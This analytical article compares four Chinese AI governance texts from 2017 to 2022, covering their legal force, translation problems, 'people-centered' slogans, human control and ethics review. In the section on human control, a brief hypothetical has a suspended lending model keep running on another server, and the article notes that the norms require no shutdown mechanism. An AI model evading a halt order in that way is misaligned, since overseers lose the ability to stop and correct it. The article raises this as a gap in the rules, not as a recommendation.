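# Chinese AI governance texts before the Global AI Governance Initiative, 2017–2022

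## The four documents, their authors and their legal force

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a set of principles for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence (AI) that China proposed to other governments in 2023. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme. The Stockholm research institute ISDP (2026) lists it among China's efforts to shape AI governance internationally. Much of the Initiative's wording comes from four earlier Chinese texts: a State Council plan of 2017, two documents that an expert committee wrote in 2019 and 2021, and a Foreign Ministry paper for a UN arms convention meeting in November 2022. These texts carry very different weight because different bodies issued them for different readers.

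### The Development Plan

The New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*) is the longest of the four documents and the only one that contains orders. The State Council, China's cabinet, signed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The council told all provincial-level governments, all ministries and commissions, and all institutions directly under the council to implement the plan conscientiously (认真贯彻执行). The plan has six parts: China's strategic situation, overall requirements, tasks, resources, "guarantee measures" (保障措施) and organisation. Most of its material on ethics and law is in the fifth part.

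Its timetable runs in three steps, each with a size for the industry and a target for ethics and law.

| By | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry (renminbi) | Related industries (renminbi) | Ethics and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some fields |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies; capacity to assess and control AI safety |
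| 2030 | World-leading overall; the world's main AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More complete system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies |

Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, put the trillion renminbi of 2030 at about 150 billion dollars.

As the last column shows, the State Council scheduled ethical norms before statutes. Its 2020 target called for ethical norms along with policies and regulations (政策法规), but only in some fields, and its 2025 target added statutes (法律). A ministry following this schedule needed an ethics document soon and a law much later. That may help explain why the first set of principles came out in June 2019, while Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, dates the first major binding regulation on algorithms to December 2021.

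One short passage sets out the plan's general approach to governance. Officials have to understand that AI's "technological attributes" and "social attributes" (技术属性和社会属性) are tightly fused. They therefore have to push research and application as far as possible while anticipating the problems these bring, so that incentives for development and "reasonable regulation" (合理规制) fit together. They are to do this by coordinating industrial, innovation and social policy (协调产业政策、创新政策与社会政策). DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the most widely used English version, obscures this point by translating the phrase as "innovate in policies and social policies". The problems the State Council had in mind were changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics (社会伦理, which DigiChina renders as "social theories"), invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations.

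The fifth part contains more concrete measures. On law, the State Council called for research into civil and criminal liability for AI applications, and for a system of traceability and accountability (追溯和问责制度). It also called for clarification of AI's "legal subjects" (法律主体) and their rights and duties. On ethics, it asked for a framework for collaboration between humans and machines, assessments of AI's potential harms and benefits, and a code of conduct. In the Chinese text, the code is for the people who develop and design AI products (研发设计人员), but DigiChina's translation omits the reference to people.

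For safety, the State Council's plan describes two layers of supervision, one holding designers to account and the other overseeing applications (设计问责和应用监督并重). Together they would cover algorithm design, product development and use. Evaluators would need methods for testing a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty, explainability and economic impact, as well as a shared test platform and a certification scheme. The plan treats employment as a near-term concern and social ethics as a long-term one. It also calls for tougher punishment for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct, which is stricter than anything in the two later committee texts.

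China would also "actively participate" in the global governance of AI and study shared problems such as "robot alienation" (机器人异化) and safety supervision. The plan does not define robot alienation, but 异化 is the usual Chinese translation of the Marxist term for people losing control of what they make and being dominated by it, so the phrase probably covers machines that escape human control. The State Council also proposed founding international AI organisations, writing standards jointly with other countries, and spreading Chinese AI technology along the Belt and Road.

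In the plan, all of this is subordinate to growth. The section on ethics and law is titled "laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI". The plan calls for safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots to be written quickly, to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology. Its first paragraph gives its purpose as seizing a strategic opportunity and building a first-mover advantage, and its guiding ideology aims at productive forces, national power and national competitiveness. The listed uses include defence and policing. The State Council expected AI to detect shifts in "group cognition" and psychology in time to help maintain social stability, and it ordered work on police products that combine video analysis with biometric identification. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies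 China, finds genuine concern for AI ethics alongside the use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. The 2017 plan already included both ethical concerns and surveillance.

The plan was more than a bid for supremacy. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers argued that its drafters were mostly looking inward, at problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. He also compared the plan to a list of wishes for Santa, with phrases included to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. This is a reason for caution when tracing a single phrase through later documents, since some phrases may have been included only to satisfy a ministry.

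Lower levels of government did act on the State Council's plan. The industry ministry wrote a three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several documents that add detail to it. The education ministry wrote an action plan for universities, and its opening lines, in CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, cite the State Council notice by number. In May 2018, the Jiangsu Commission of Economy and Information Technology's *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* (2018) passed the national plan and the industry ministry's plan down to Jiangsu's cities and counties.

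### The governance committee and the Governance Principles

The State Council also ordered the creation of an office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the plan, and of a committee to advise on strategy. Both date from a meeting on 15 November 2017. According to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, the office brought together 15 ministries and commissions, and the committee had 27 members, five of them from industry.

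In early 2019 the office set up a third body, the governance committee, which wrote the next two texts. It was created in February according to Liu's (2019) *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, but the committee's chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, gave March, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The introduction to the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) lists the reasons for creating the committee: the healthy development of AI, research on legal, ethical and social questions, and the promotion of global AI governance.

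The new committee had seven members. Five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one from the online retailer JD.com and one from Megvii, which is known for facial recognition. Xue also sat on the 27-member advisory committee. The new committee's main job for 2019 was to draft the Governance Principles. It collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various outside parties. According to New America, the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting.

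The document, dated 17 June 2019, fills about two pages, with a preamble and eight principles for all "parties related to AI development". The committee called it a framework and a guide to action. It included no procedure for complaints, inspections or sanctions, but it had official backing. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, told a Beijing conference that October that the principles showed China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Zeng Yi, a committee member, told Liu to expect more concrete measures in the new AI pilot zones, the first of which were in Beijing and Shanghai.

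### The Ethical Norms

The same committee issued the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021, after special investigations, drafting and a round of consultation. The Ethical Norms state in their opening sentence that they implement the Development Plan and work out the Governance Principles in detail (细化落实). The table gives the headings of both committee texts in their original order; items in the same row do not necessarily correspond.

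| No. | Governance Principles (2019) | Basic Ethical Norms (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmony and friendliness (和谐友好) | Advancing human welfare (增进人类福祉) |
| 2 | Fairness and justice (公平公正) | Promoting fairness and justice (促进公平公正) |
| 3 | Inclusivity and sharing (包容共享) | Protecting privacy and security (保护隐私安全) |
| 4 | Respect for privacy (尊重隐私) | Ensuring controllability and trustworthiness (确保可控可信) |
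| 5 | Safety and controllability (安全可控) | Strengthening accountability (强化责任担当) |
| 6 | Shared responsibility (共担责任) | Improving ethical literacy (提升伦理素养) |
| 7 | Open collaboration (开放协作) | |
| 8 | Agile governance (敏捷治理) | |

The 2021 text looks much more like a regulation than its predecessor does. The full version, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, has 25 articles in six chapters. It sets out six basic norms, then 18 specific ones: five for management, four for research and development, four for supply and five for use. Some use the verbs of Chinese statutes. For example, suppliers "must not" (不得) sell products that fall short of quality standards, and users are "strictly prohibited" (严禁) from endangering national security.

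CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), points out that the norms contain neither a method of enforcement nor any punishments. A company that sells a dangerous product may well break some other law, and would then be punished under that law. The last chapter leaves interpretation to the committee and allows government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms (the verb is 可, "may").

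AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, misleadingly labels the norms as proposed but not enacted, and as applying mainly to the private sector. The norms took effect on the day of publication, under Article 25. Article 2 covers people who plan strategy, make policy and supervise others, and Article 7 forbids them to use their power improperly against people or organisations. The norms have no law behind them, but some of their vocabulary later appeared in a more official text. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that ten government departments told ethics reviewers to focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, which are the subjects of three of the six basic norms.

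### The ethics position paper

The Foreign Ministry wrote the fourth text for other governments. Chinese diplomats submitted it in Geneva on 16 November 2022, at a meeting of the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty. Manifund's *China's Incoming AI Ethics Leadership Push*, an essay on a funding site, lists the text's topics as regulation, research and development, use, and international cooperation.

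The three kinds of document differ in authority roughly as follows. A State Council plan binds ministries and provinces but creates no offences for companies or citizens. An expert committee's guidance is soft law and has consequences only if a body with regulatory power adopts it. A Foreign Ministry position paper sets out China's position for other states and places no obligations on anyone in China.

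### Officials, scholars and companies

The mixed membership of the governance committee is typical of how China makes AI ethics policy. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces that policy to a fairly stable group of people from government, academia and business who learn from one another while working on shared problems. Government actors cultivate and lead the group. The committee fits this description well. None of its seven members was a ministry official, but an office of 15 ministries and commissions created it.

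Scholars and companies can influence the wording of China's AI rules. Sheehan finds that provisions in the binding rules often originate with think tanks and academics, and names Xue Lan among the notable contributors to the debate. The internet company Tencent replaced the politically toxic word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis", which ended up in the title of a 2022 regulation. Industry also wrote its own ethics texts. Weeks before the Governance Principles appeared, an alliance whose vice-chairs include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei published a draft pledge on self-discipline, according to New America's *Translation* of it.

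Xi seems to have been less directly involved. Sheehan sees little sign of him managing AI rules in detail and credits him with setting the direction, for example in a 2018 speech that called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. The State Council had used the same three adjectives (安全、可靠、可控) in the Development Plan a year earlier.

Rivalry between ministries probably also partly explains why the 2019 and 2021 texts are not binding. Creemers and colleagues saw the Development Plan as a way for the Ministry of Science and Technology to stay relevant as its influence waned. According to Sheehan, that ministry led on the early plan and on ethics principles, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, took charge of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The science ministry co-signed neither set of rules. It mainly handles research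 and development, so it was better placed to publish principles than to regulate internet companies.

Researchers disagree about how much China wanted to lead the world on AI ethics. Roberts and colleagues read the Development Plan as aiming to make China the driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI. Sheehan calls such leadership a "nice-to-have", and notes that a government seeking it would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, a minor topic in the international debate. But his evidence comes from the binding domestic rules, which were mostly the work of the Cyberspace Administration. It is less relevant to the governance committee, whose founders made global governance one of its tasks.

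## "People-centered AI" and "AI for good"

English translators use "people-centered" for two Chinese phrases that mean different things. The first, 以人民为中心 ("with the people at the centre"), uses 人民, a political word for the people of a country, which in Party documents normally means the people of China. The second, 以人为本 ("with human beings as the foundation"), uses 人, which can mean a single person or human beings in general. The State Council used the first phrase in the Development Plan, and the governance committee used the second in the Ethical Norms. The committee's Governance Principles contain neither phrase. "AI for good" (智能向善, roughly "intelligence directed towards the good") appears in only one of the four texts, the ethics position paper, next to "people-centered".

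### Two Party phrases

Both versions of "people-centered" were Communist Party doctrine before anyone applied them to AI. The older is 以人为本. Liu Lijuan (2012), in *科学发展观的"以人为本"与中国传统的民本思想*, traces it to the third plenum of the sixteenth Central Committee, held in 2003 under Hu Jintao. Fewsmith, in *Promoting the Scientific Development Concept*, describes the "people-centered" approach of those years as a correction after officials had pursued economic growth, sometimes with false figures, and neglected the welfare of people left behind in the hinterland. The Party congress of 2007 then made the phrase a core governing idea, according to Yang Jinhai's *"以人为本"与"为人民服务"辨析*.

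The phrase "people-centered" comes from Xi Jinping, who first proposed "people-centered development" in October 2015, according to Xinhua's *Xictionary* (2024). *以新发展理念引领发展*, a Chinese explanation of the doctrine, describes it as development that is for the people, relies on the people and shares its fruits among the people. The Party keeps the leading role, since the first point of Xi's own definition, as given in Kuhn's CGTN commentary *What is China's 'people-centered philosophy'?* (2020), is that the Party unites and leads the people and so secures them a better life. Kuhn adds that foreigners may hear a platitude, but that Chinese officials take such phrases seriously because their careers depend on it.

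In the Development Plan, the State Council mentioned people-centered development thinking in half a sentence, saying that building an "intelligent society" would put it into practice by improving people's livelihoods and welfare. Elsewhere in the plan, the council called for an AI transition centred on humanity's sustainable development (以人类可持续发展为中心的智能化). DigiChina's translation reverses this to "intelligentization as the center of humanity's sustainable development". The Chinese sentence turns immediately to national power and competitiveness, so the drafters evidently saw no conflict between serving humanity and strengthening China.

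Chinese scholars disagree about what the 人 in 以人为本 covers. Xu Chun (2004), in *以人为本与人类中心主义辨析*, includes the dignity, equal rights and individuality of each person, as well as the survival and overall interests of humanity. The legal scholar Zhang Ligang (张立刚) reports that many writers take the phrase to mean putting people's rights first. Zhang objects that a theory built on individual rights overlooks society as a whole and ignores how inequality limits people's choices. A reader therefore can't infer a commitment to individual rights from the slogan alone.

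The difference matters because the interests of a state's people, of individuals and of humanity can conflict. A Chinese lead in AI might enrich the people of China at the expense of other countries. A medical system trained on hospital records might help patients everywhere while exposing private information about the patients whose records it used. The four texts mention all three beneficiaries, in different proportions.

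| Text | Whose good | Rights and interests | Slogans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development Plan (2017) | The people (人民); humanity's sustainable development | Personal privacy, as something AI may violate | 以人民为中心 |
| Governance Principles (2019) | Humanity's common well-being | 人类权益; the individual's right to know and to choose | None |
| Ethical Norms (2021) | Human well-being; the public interest | Human rights (人权); privacy, freedom, dignity | 以人为本 |
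| Ethics position paper (2022) | The common well-being of all mankind | "Legitimate rights and interests of all groups"; individual privacy | 以人为本 and 智能向善 |

Officials don't strictly separate the two terms. China's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (中国代表团, 2024) spoke of AI that is "for good and for the people" (向善为民). It gave the aim as the well-being of the people (人民福祉), even though it was addressing an international body and had just cited the Initiative, whose goal is the well-being of humanity.

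### What "good" means

AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) opens by advocating "a people-centered approach and the principle of AI for good", but it doesn't define "AI for good". It comes closest when it then says that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, support sustainable development and add to the common well-being of all mankind. *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022), a China Daily report on the position paper, uses "people-oriented" instead of "people-centered".

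The English slogan "AI for good" was in use well before China's diplomats used it in Geneva. The annual AI for Good Global Summit dates from 2017. In August 2022, three months before the ethics position paper, *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future* (Zhu and Chen, 2022) called promoting "AI for good" a hot topic in global governance and said that China adhered to a "people-centered" principle.

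The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released in May 2019, had already stated the idea more fully. Their lead drafter, Zeng Yi, also sat on the governance committee. The first principle, "Do Good", says AI should benefit all mankind and the environment. The second, "For Humanity", says AI should serve humanity's overall interests and developers should "sufficiently" respect human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. The principles thus list the individual's claims separately from the general good. The Governance Principles, released three weeks later, express both more briefly.

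### The first Governance Principle

The first of the eight principles, "harmony and friendliness", makes increasing humanity's common well-being the goal (目标) of AI development. It requires development to conform to human values and ethics, promote harmony between humans and machines, and serve the progress of civilisation. As a premise (前提), development must safeguard societal security (社会安全) and respect human rights and interests (人类权益). Developers and users should avoid misuse, and the committee prohibits abuse and malicious use.

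The premise must hold while developers pursue the goal, so they couldn't justify violating 人类权益 by pointing to a gain in well-being. But the premise includes both security and 人类权益, and the committee gave no rule for cases where they conflict.

The meaning of 人类权益 is harder to settle. 人类 means humanity or human beings, and 权益 combines rights (权利) with interests (利益). New America translated the phrase as "human rights", as did the English version in China Daily, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019). But the principles never use 人权, the ordinary Chinese term for human rights. The Chinese text of the Initiative repeated the whole premise word for word in 2023, and the English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), translated 人类权益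 as "the rights and interests of humanity".

The translation "human rights" makes the 2019 principle sound more protective of individuals than the Chinese does. A human right belongs to each person, who can assert it against a government, whereas the interests of humanity are collective and somebody has to represent them.

But reading 人类 literally as "humanity" can also go too far. The sixth principle promises a 人类知情权, or "humanity's right to know", about the risks of AI applications, and the Ethical Norms give 人类 the right to refuse an AI service. Humanity can't collectively refuse a service, so in these passages the word must mean human users as opposed to machines. The committee may have intended the same contrast in the first principle. The translation "the rights and interests of human beings" would leave both readings open.

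### The first Ethical Norm

Two years later, the same committee did include the term "human rights" (人权). The first basic norm, "advancing human welfare", opens with "people-centered" (以人为本). Under it, everyone the norms cover must follow humanity's common values, respect human rights and humanity's fundamental interests, and comply with "national or regional ethics" (国家或地区伦理道德). The next sentence requires them to give priority to the public interest (坚持公共利益优先), improve livelihoods and strengthen people's "sense of gain" and "sense of happiness" (获得感幸福感).

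These requirements can conflict. If a country's prevailing morality disapproves of something that human rights protect, the Ethical Norms call on a company operating there to respect both, but don't rank them. The clause on the public interest gives it priority without specifying over what. It could be aimed at companies that put profit before safety, but it could equally support an official who puts public order before one person's privacy. "Public interest" is also narrower than the well-being of humanity, since it presumably refers to the public of a particular country.

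The committee also dropped the word "premise", which in 2019 had made respect for 人类权益 a condition of AI development. The 2021 text used the standard term for human rights, but listed them as one item among several and then gave priority to the public interest. Whether individuals gained depends on whether the new term matters more than the loss of that condition. The later articles add some protection. Article 7 requires those who manage AI to respect privacy, freedom, dignity and security.

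The 2022 position paper went back to vaguer terms. Its recommendations to governments don't mention human rights or the priority of the public interest. They do include safeguarding individual privacy, letting people revoke permission to use their data, and guaranteeing the public's rights to knowledge and "meaningful participation".

### A hard case: reading the public mood

A good test of these ideas is the State Council's hope, in the Development Plan, that AI would track "group cognition" and so help maintain social stability. The council calls AI's contribution to that stability irreplaceable (不可替代), in a paragraph that also promises better education, medical care and care for the elderly. Privacy comes up only in the next paragraph, among the risks. The council doesn't connect the two passages, although tracking a population's mood requires collecting data about people.

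Suppose a city government uses such a system to gauge the public mood from social media posts. It could argue that early warning of panic or unrest protects residents, and that knowing what upsets people helps it improve services. Because the Ethical Norms describe well-being partly as a feeling, the city might also cite its readings of the public mood as evidence of success. But residents may seem calm only because they have stopped complaining, and the city would be deciding for them what their well-being requires.

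Secret monitoring of identifiable people, however, would be hard to reconcile with the texts' privacy provisions. The Governance Principles protect the individual's right to know and to choose, and call for limits at every stage from the collection of personal information to its use. The Ethical Norms add consent and necessity. These rules might not cover monitoring of anonymous groups, because they apply to personal information and the State Council wrote of "group" cognition.

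On the public interest, the city would cite the priority clause and Article 20, which strictly prohibits harm to public safety and the public interest. Residents would cite Article 7's ban on the improper use of power against lawful rights and interests, but what counts as "improper" or "lawful" depends on Chinese law and the bodies that apply it. Residents can therefore use the texts to argue against the system, but the only explicit ranking in the texts favours the public interest, which the city has the better claim to represent.

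### The comparison with EU principles

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) examined whether such principles mean the same in China and Europe. Earlier surveys of AI ethics codes had found broad agreement. One sorted 84 documents into 11 clusters of principles, and another found eight themes across 36 documents. Fung and Etienne doubted that similar wording reflected shared ethics. They compared the eight Governance Principles with the seven requirements of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and used philosophy, political history, opinion polls and science fiction to explain the differences.

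A comparison of AI principles from a Chinese committee and an EU group finds that the Chinese principles describe a collective good to work towards, while the European ones protect individuals from specified harms. It traces the first approach to a Confucian idea of "rule for the people" by virtuous leaders, and the second to the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarianism. On fairness, the EU group names characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and disability, whereas the Chinese committee writes about regional disparities and data monopolies.

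Privacy is their clearest example of one word with two meanings. European rules protect personal data from both companies and the state. By their account, Chinese guidelines restrict companies and malicious actors, but the state retains full access. They say Chinese citizens readily accept this because they trust their government.

Some of the textual evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fung and Etienne worked from China Daily's English translation. They contrast the EU's demand that AI "must" be fair with a Chinese aim to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The Chinese phrase, 消除偏见和歧视 ("eliminate bias and discrimination"), has no such qualification. China Daily also made the privacy principle stricter, writing that the theft and leaking of personal data "should be strictly prohibited" where the committee wrote only that it "opposes" (反对) them. The Chinese text does support their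 transparency example, since the committee asked developers to "continuously improve" transparency (不断提升). The fairness contrast is also overdrawn, because the regional disparities and monopolies come from the third principle, on inclusion. The second principle, on fairness, covers equal opportunity and discrimination in data and algorithms.

Recent Party doctrine is a more direct source for the "people-centered" wording than Confucius. Liu Lijuan argues that 以人为本 inherits something from 民本, the traditional idea that the people are the foundation of the state, but differs from it in essence. Li Cunshan (2005), in *"人本"与"民本"*, likewise treats the human-based and people-based ideas as linked but distinct.

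The point about state access to data is stronger, though Article 7 of the later Ethical Norms complicates it by covering officials. Surveillance is also not unique to China. Fung and Etienne cite a Carnegie Endowment study in which 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance systems, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Those figures count countries that use the technology but don't measure how far the law restrains them. Fung and Etienne consider the two sets of principles complementary despite their differences and recommend adopting them together.

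### Who defines the good

Critics can fairly object that "people-centered" leaves the state to decide what is good for people. Fung and Etienne, who are sympathetic to the Chinese principles, call them "paternalistic guidelines" that assume trust in the state. The Decoding China Project, which interprets official Chinese vocabulary, similarly objects that the Party has used the word "development" for three decades to suggest that economic growth can replace a discussion of human rights and democracy. The ethics position paper also supports this objection, because it encourages governments to build AI ethics systems "suited to their national conditions".

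Defenders can reply that the texts name individual rights and agree with international principles. Zhu and Chen cite China's active part in shaping UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the G20's AI principles. Zeng (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, presents the position paper as a call for global consensus with mutual respect. The Ethical Norms came out two months before UNESCO's member states adopted the final recommendation, *人工智能伦理问题建议书* (2021), on 23 November 2021, so they can't simply be a copy of it. But China's agreement with the international principles is less surprising if it helped write them.

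The reply counters the claim that the Chinese texts care only about the collective, but it is a weaker answer to the question of who decides what is in the public interest. The EU group wanted people to be able to contest decisions made by AI systems and by the humans operating them, and to obtain redress. Under the Ethical Norms, suppliers should respond to users' feedback and prepare compensation for losses, but the Norms include no way for a citizen to challenge an official's view of the public interest.

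## Human control, responsibility and ethics review

The word "controllable" (可控) appears in the Development Plan, the Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms, but what is to be controlled changes. In 2017 the State Council wanted to control the development of AI in China. In 2019 the governance committee treated controllability as a property of AI systems, and in 2021 the committee gave people rights against those systems.

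### Three meanings of control

The 2017 plan applies "safe, reliable and controllable" to development (发展), so the phrase refers to officials steering a technology and an industry. A ministry could comply by anticipating risks and slowing a risky application, even if nobody could switch off a particular machine.

Two years later, the governance committee dropped the word "development" and wrote in the preamble to its Governance Principles that AI itself should be safe, reliable and controllable. The fifth principle, in New America's translation, lists controllability as an engineering quality, alongside transparency, explainability and reliability. Developers should keep improving all four, and gradually make their systems auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. The committee set no minimum level that a system must reach before it can be sold, so a developer whose system is still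 hard to control can comply by improving it.

Article 12 of the Ethical Norms keeps this engineering sense and adds "verifiable" and "predictable" to the list. But the fourth basic norm focuses on people and gives them full power to make their own decisions (充分自主决策权). They may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may leave an interaction with AI or halt a system's operation at any time, so that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

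A system can be controllable in one of these senses but not the other. Engineers might be able to log and predict everything a hospital's triage software does, while patients cannot opt out of it. Anyone can switch off a chatbot on their own phone, even if its makers cannot explain its answers.

English translations of the 2021 norm differ on two important words. The Chinese verb for halting a system is 中止, "suspend", which normally leaves open the possibility of starting again. CSET translates it as "terminate", the usual meaning of 终止, a different verb with the same pronunciation. The English copy in AGORA has "suspend", but it also has "meaningful human control", and the Chinese has no word for "meaningful". "Meaningful human control" is an established term in the debate over autonomous weapons, where it sets a standard for the quality of a person's control, and the committee didn't adopt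 that standard in 2021.

### A bank's lending assistant

Under the definitions in Article 2, a bank that buys an AI model to score loan applications and recommend decisions to its loan officers is a user, because it purchases and operates the model. It is also a supplier, because it runs a service for customers. The applicants are users too, since "use" includes consumption.

An applicant may refuse to have the model score her. Under Article 16, suppliers should inform users that a service involves AI, label its functions and limits, and provide a simple way to leave the AI mode. Under Article 19, users of AI, such as the bank, should respect other people's right not to use it. The bank therefore needs another way to assess her, presumably through a human officer. But the committee did not require that this alternative be as quick or offer the same interest rate, and it asked for alternatives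 for vulnerable groups only "as needed" (根据需要). If a human decision takes three weeks and the applicant needs the money on Friday, her right to refuse is of little use. The committee also did not say whether an applicant who withdraws late can make the bank disregard a score it already has.

Who may halt the model is less clear. The right belongs to "humans" (人类), which could mean the loan officer, the bank's management, the vendor or a regulator. It can hardly mean that one applicant may stop the model for everyone. Under Article 17, suppliers should be ready to help "relevant parties" (相关主体) intervene in a system "in accordance with laws and rules" (依法依规), so the answer has to come from other law or from the bank's own procedures.

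These people may also disagree. A loan officer might notice that the model rejects almost everyone from one district and want to suspend it, while the head of lending wants to keep using it because thousands of applications are waiting. The officer can cite Article 13, on avoiding bias, but the committee gave neither of them the final word. Either way, a human controls the model, so the principle of human control can't settle their dispute.

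The Ethical Norms also don't cover what happens if a system acts against a halt order. A right to halt a system is only useful if the system stops, but the norms are addressed to people and organisations, and the committee didn't require a shutdown mechanism, a test of one, or an outside party able to cut a system off. Suppose a copy of the lending model kept processing applications on another server after the bank had suspended it. Article 17 would require the bank to reduce its losses and prevent systemic failures, and the norm on accountability would require it to find out who was responsible, but neither covers how the bank would regain control.

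### Responsible AI

The Governance Principles, subtitled "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence", place responsibility on people. Under the sixth principle, developers, users and other parties should have a strong sense of social responsibility and self-discipline, and obey laws and ethical norms. An accountability mechanism should set out the duties of developers, users and beneficiaries.

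Sharing responsibility makes sense when harm has several causes. If a bank's lending model discriminates, the vendor may have trained it on skewed data and the bank may have ignored warning signs. But without a rule for dividing responsibility, each can blame the other.

The committee went further in the Ethical Norms by making humans the "ultimate responsible party" (最终责任主体). A bank, for example, therefore can't tell a rejected applicant that the model is to blame. This also partly answers the State Council's 2017 call to clarify AI's "legal subjects", since final responsibility stays with humans whatever status AI acquires. The committee still didn't specify which humans are responsible. It repeated its call from two years earlier for an accountability mechanism and told the parties not to evade investigation.

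### Five of the 18 specific norms

Five of the specific norms show how widely the committee's demands range.

| Article | Applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 8, risk prevention | Managers of AI, including policymakers and regulators | Monitor and assess risks systematically; set up an effective early-warning mechanism |
| 10, self-discipline | Researchers and developers | Review their own work; do no research that violates ethics |
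| 11, data quality | Researchers and developers | Follow data laws from collection to disclosure; make data more complete, timely, consistent, standardised and accurate |
| 16, user rights | Suppliers | Disclose the use of AI and its limits; secure informed consent; offer an easy way out |
| 17, emergencies | Suppliers | Prepare emergency and compensation plans; monitor systems; respond to feedback; help others intervene |

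Some of these are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a bank tells applicants that a model is scoring them, and an auditor with access to the data could test the model's accuracy. An outsider can hardly tell whether a developer has "consciously" (自觉) reviewed its own research. AGORA's copy translates this self-review (自我审查) as "self-censorship", which is possible but unlikely here. 审查 also means "review" in "ethics review" (伦理审查), which Article 13 tells developers to strengthen when they collect data and write algorithms. The committee didn't say who should carry out that review.

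### Agile governance and more advanced AI

The committee's eighth Governance Principle is agile governance (敏捷治理), which is meant for a technology that changes faster than rules do. It involves respecting the natural laws of AI's development, promoting innovation, and looking for and resolving risks along the way. In the final clause, the committee calls on people to continue studying and anticipating the risks of increasingly advanced AI, and to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. The committee didn't define "more advanced" AI or assign the research to anyone.

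The Ethical Norms omit the clause on research into more advanced AI. Article 5 keeps the term "agile governance" and directs managers to recognise AI's potential and limits, keep improving their methods and avoid rushing for quick results (急功近利). Article 8 covers the potential risks of AI development in general. The omission is unfortunate because research on more advanced AI would study problems such as a system that ignores a halt order.

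In 2022 the Party leadership and the State Council extended agile governance to all of science and technology and described it more concretely, calling on officials to track ethical risks, give early warning, and adjust "governance methods and ethical norms" as problems appear. This flexibility can help regulators tighten rules quickly, but companies can also use it to argue that a rule would be premature.

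### From norms to ethics review

Officials were already building a system of ethics review with some legal force when the Ethical Norms came out. *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) reports that two months earlier, in July 2021, the science ministry published guidelines calling on universities, laboratories and companies to set up review committees. Sheehan considered this the lightest of three Chinese approaches to AI governance because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves.

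The legal basis for ethics review is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021, China Daily's English version), which took effect on 1 January 2022. Article 103 requires research institutions, universities, companies and public institutions to set up and use an ethics review mechanism. Article 107 prohibits research and commercialisation that compromise scientific ethics. Under Article 112, authorities can order violators to correct the problem, recover public funds and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can also publicise the offence, impose administrative penalties and temporarily ban violators from state-funded research. Several of these sanctions would hurt a university more than a company that pays for its own research.

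The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council then issued their Opinions in March 2022. AGORA's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) reproduces a CSET translation. The Opinions carry more political authority than the Ethical Norms, since the two offices ordered all regions and departments to implement them. They call for high-risk research to be listed and registered, and for important ethics norms to be turned into laws and regulations in good time. Violators can lose funding, honours and professional certificates, and Party members also face Party discipline. The Opinions also promote 科技向善 ("technology directed towards the good"), eight months before Chinese diplomats used the similar phrase 智能向善 in Geneva.

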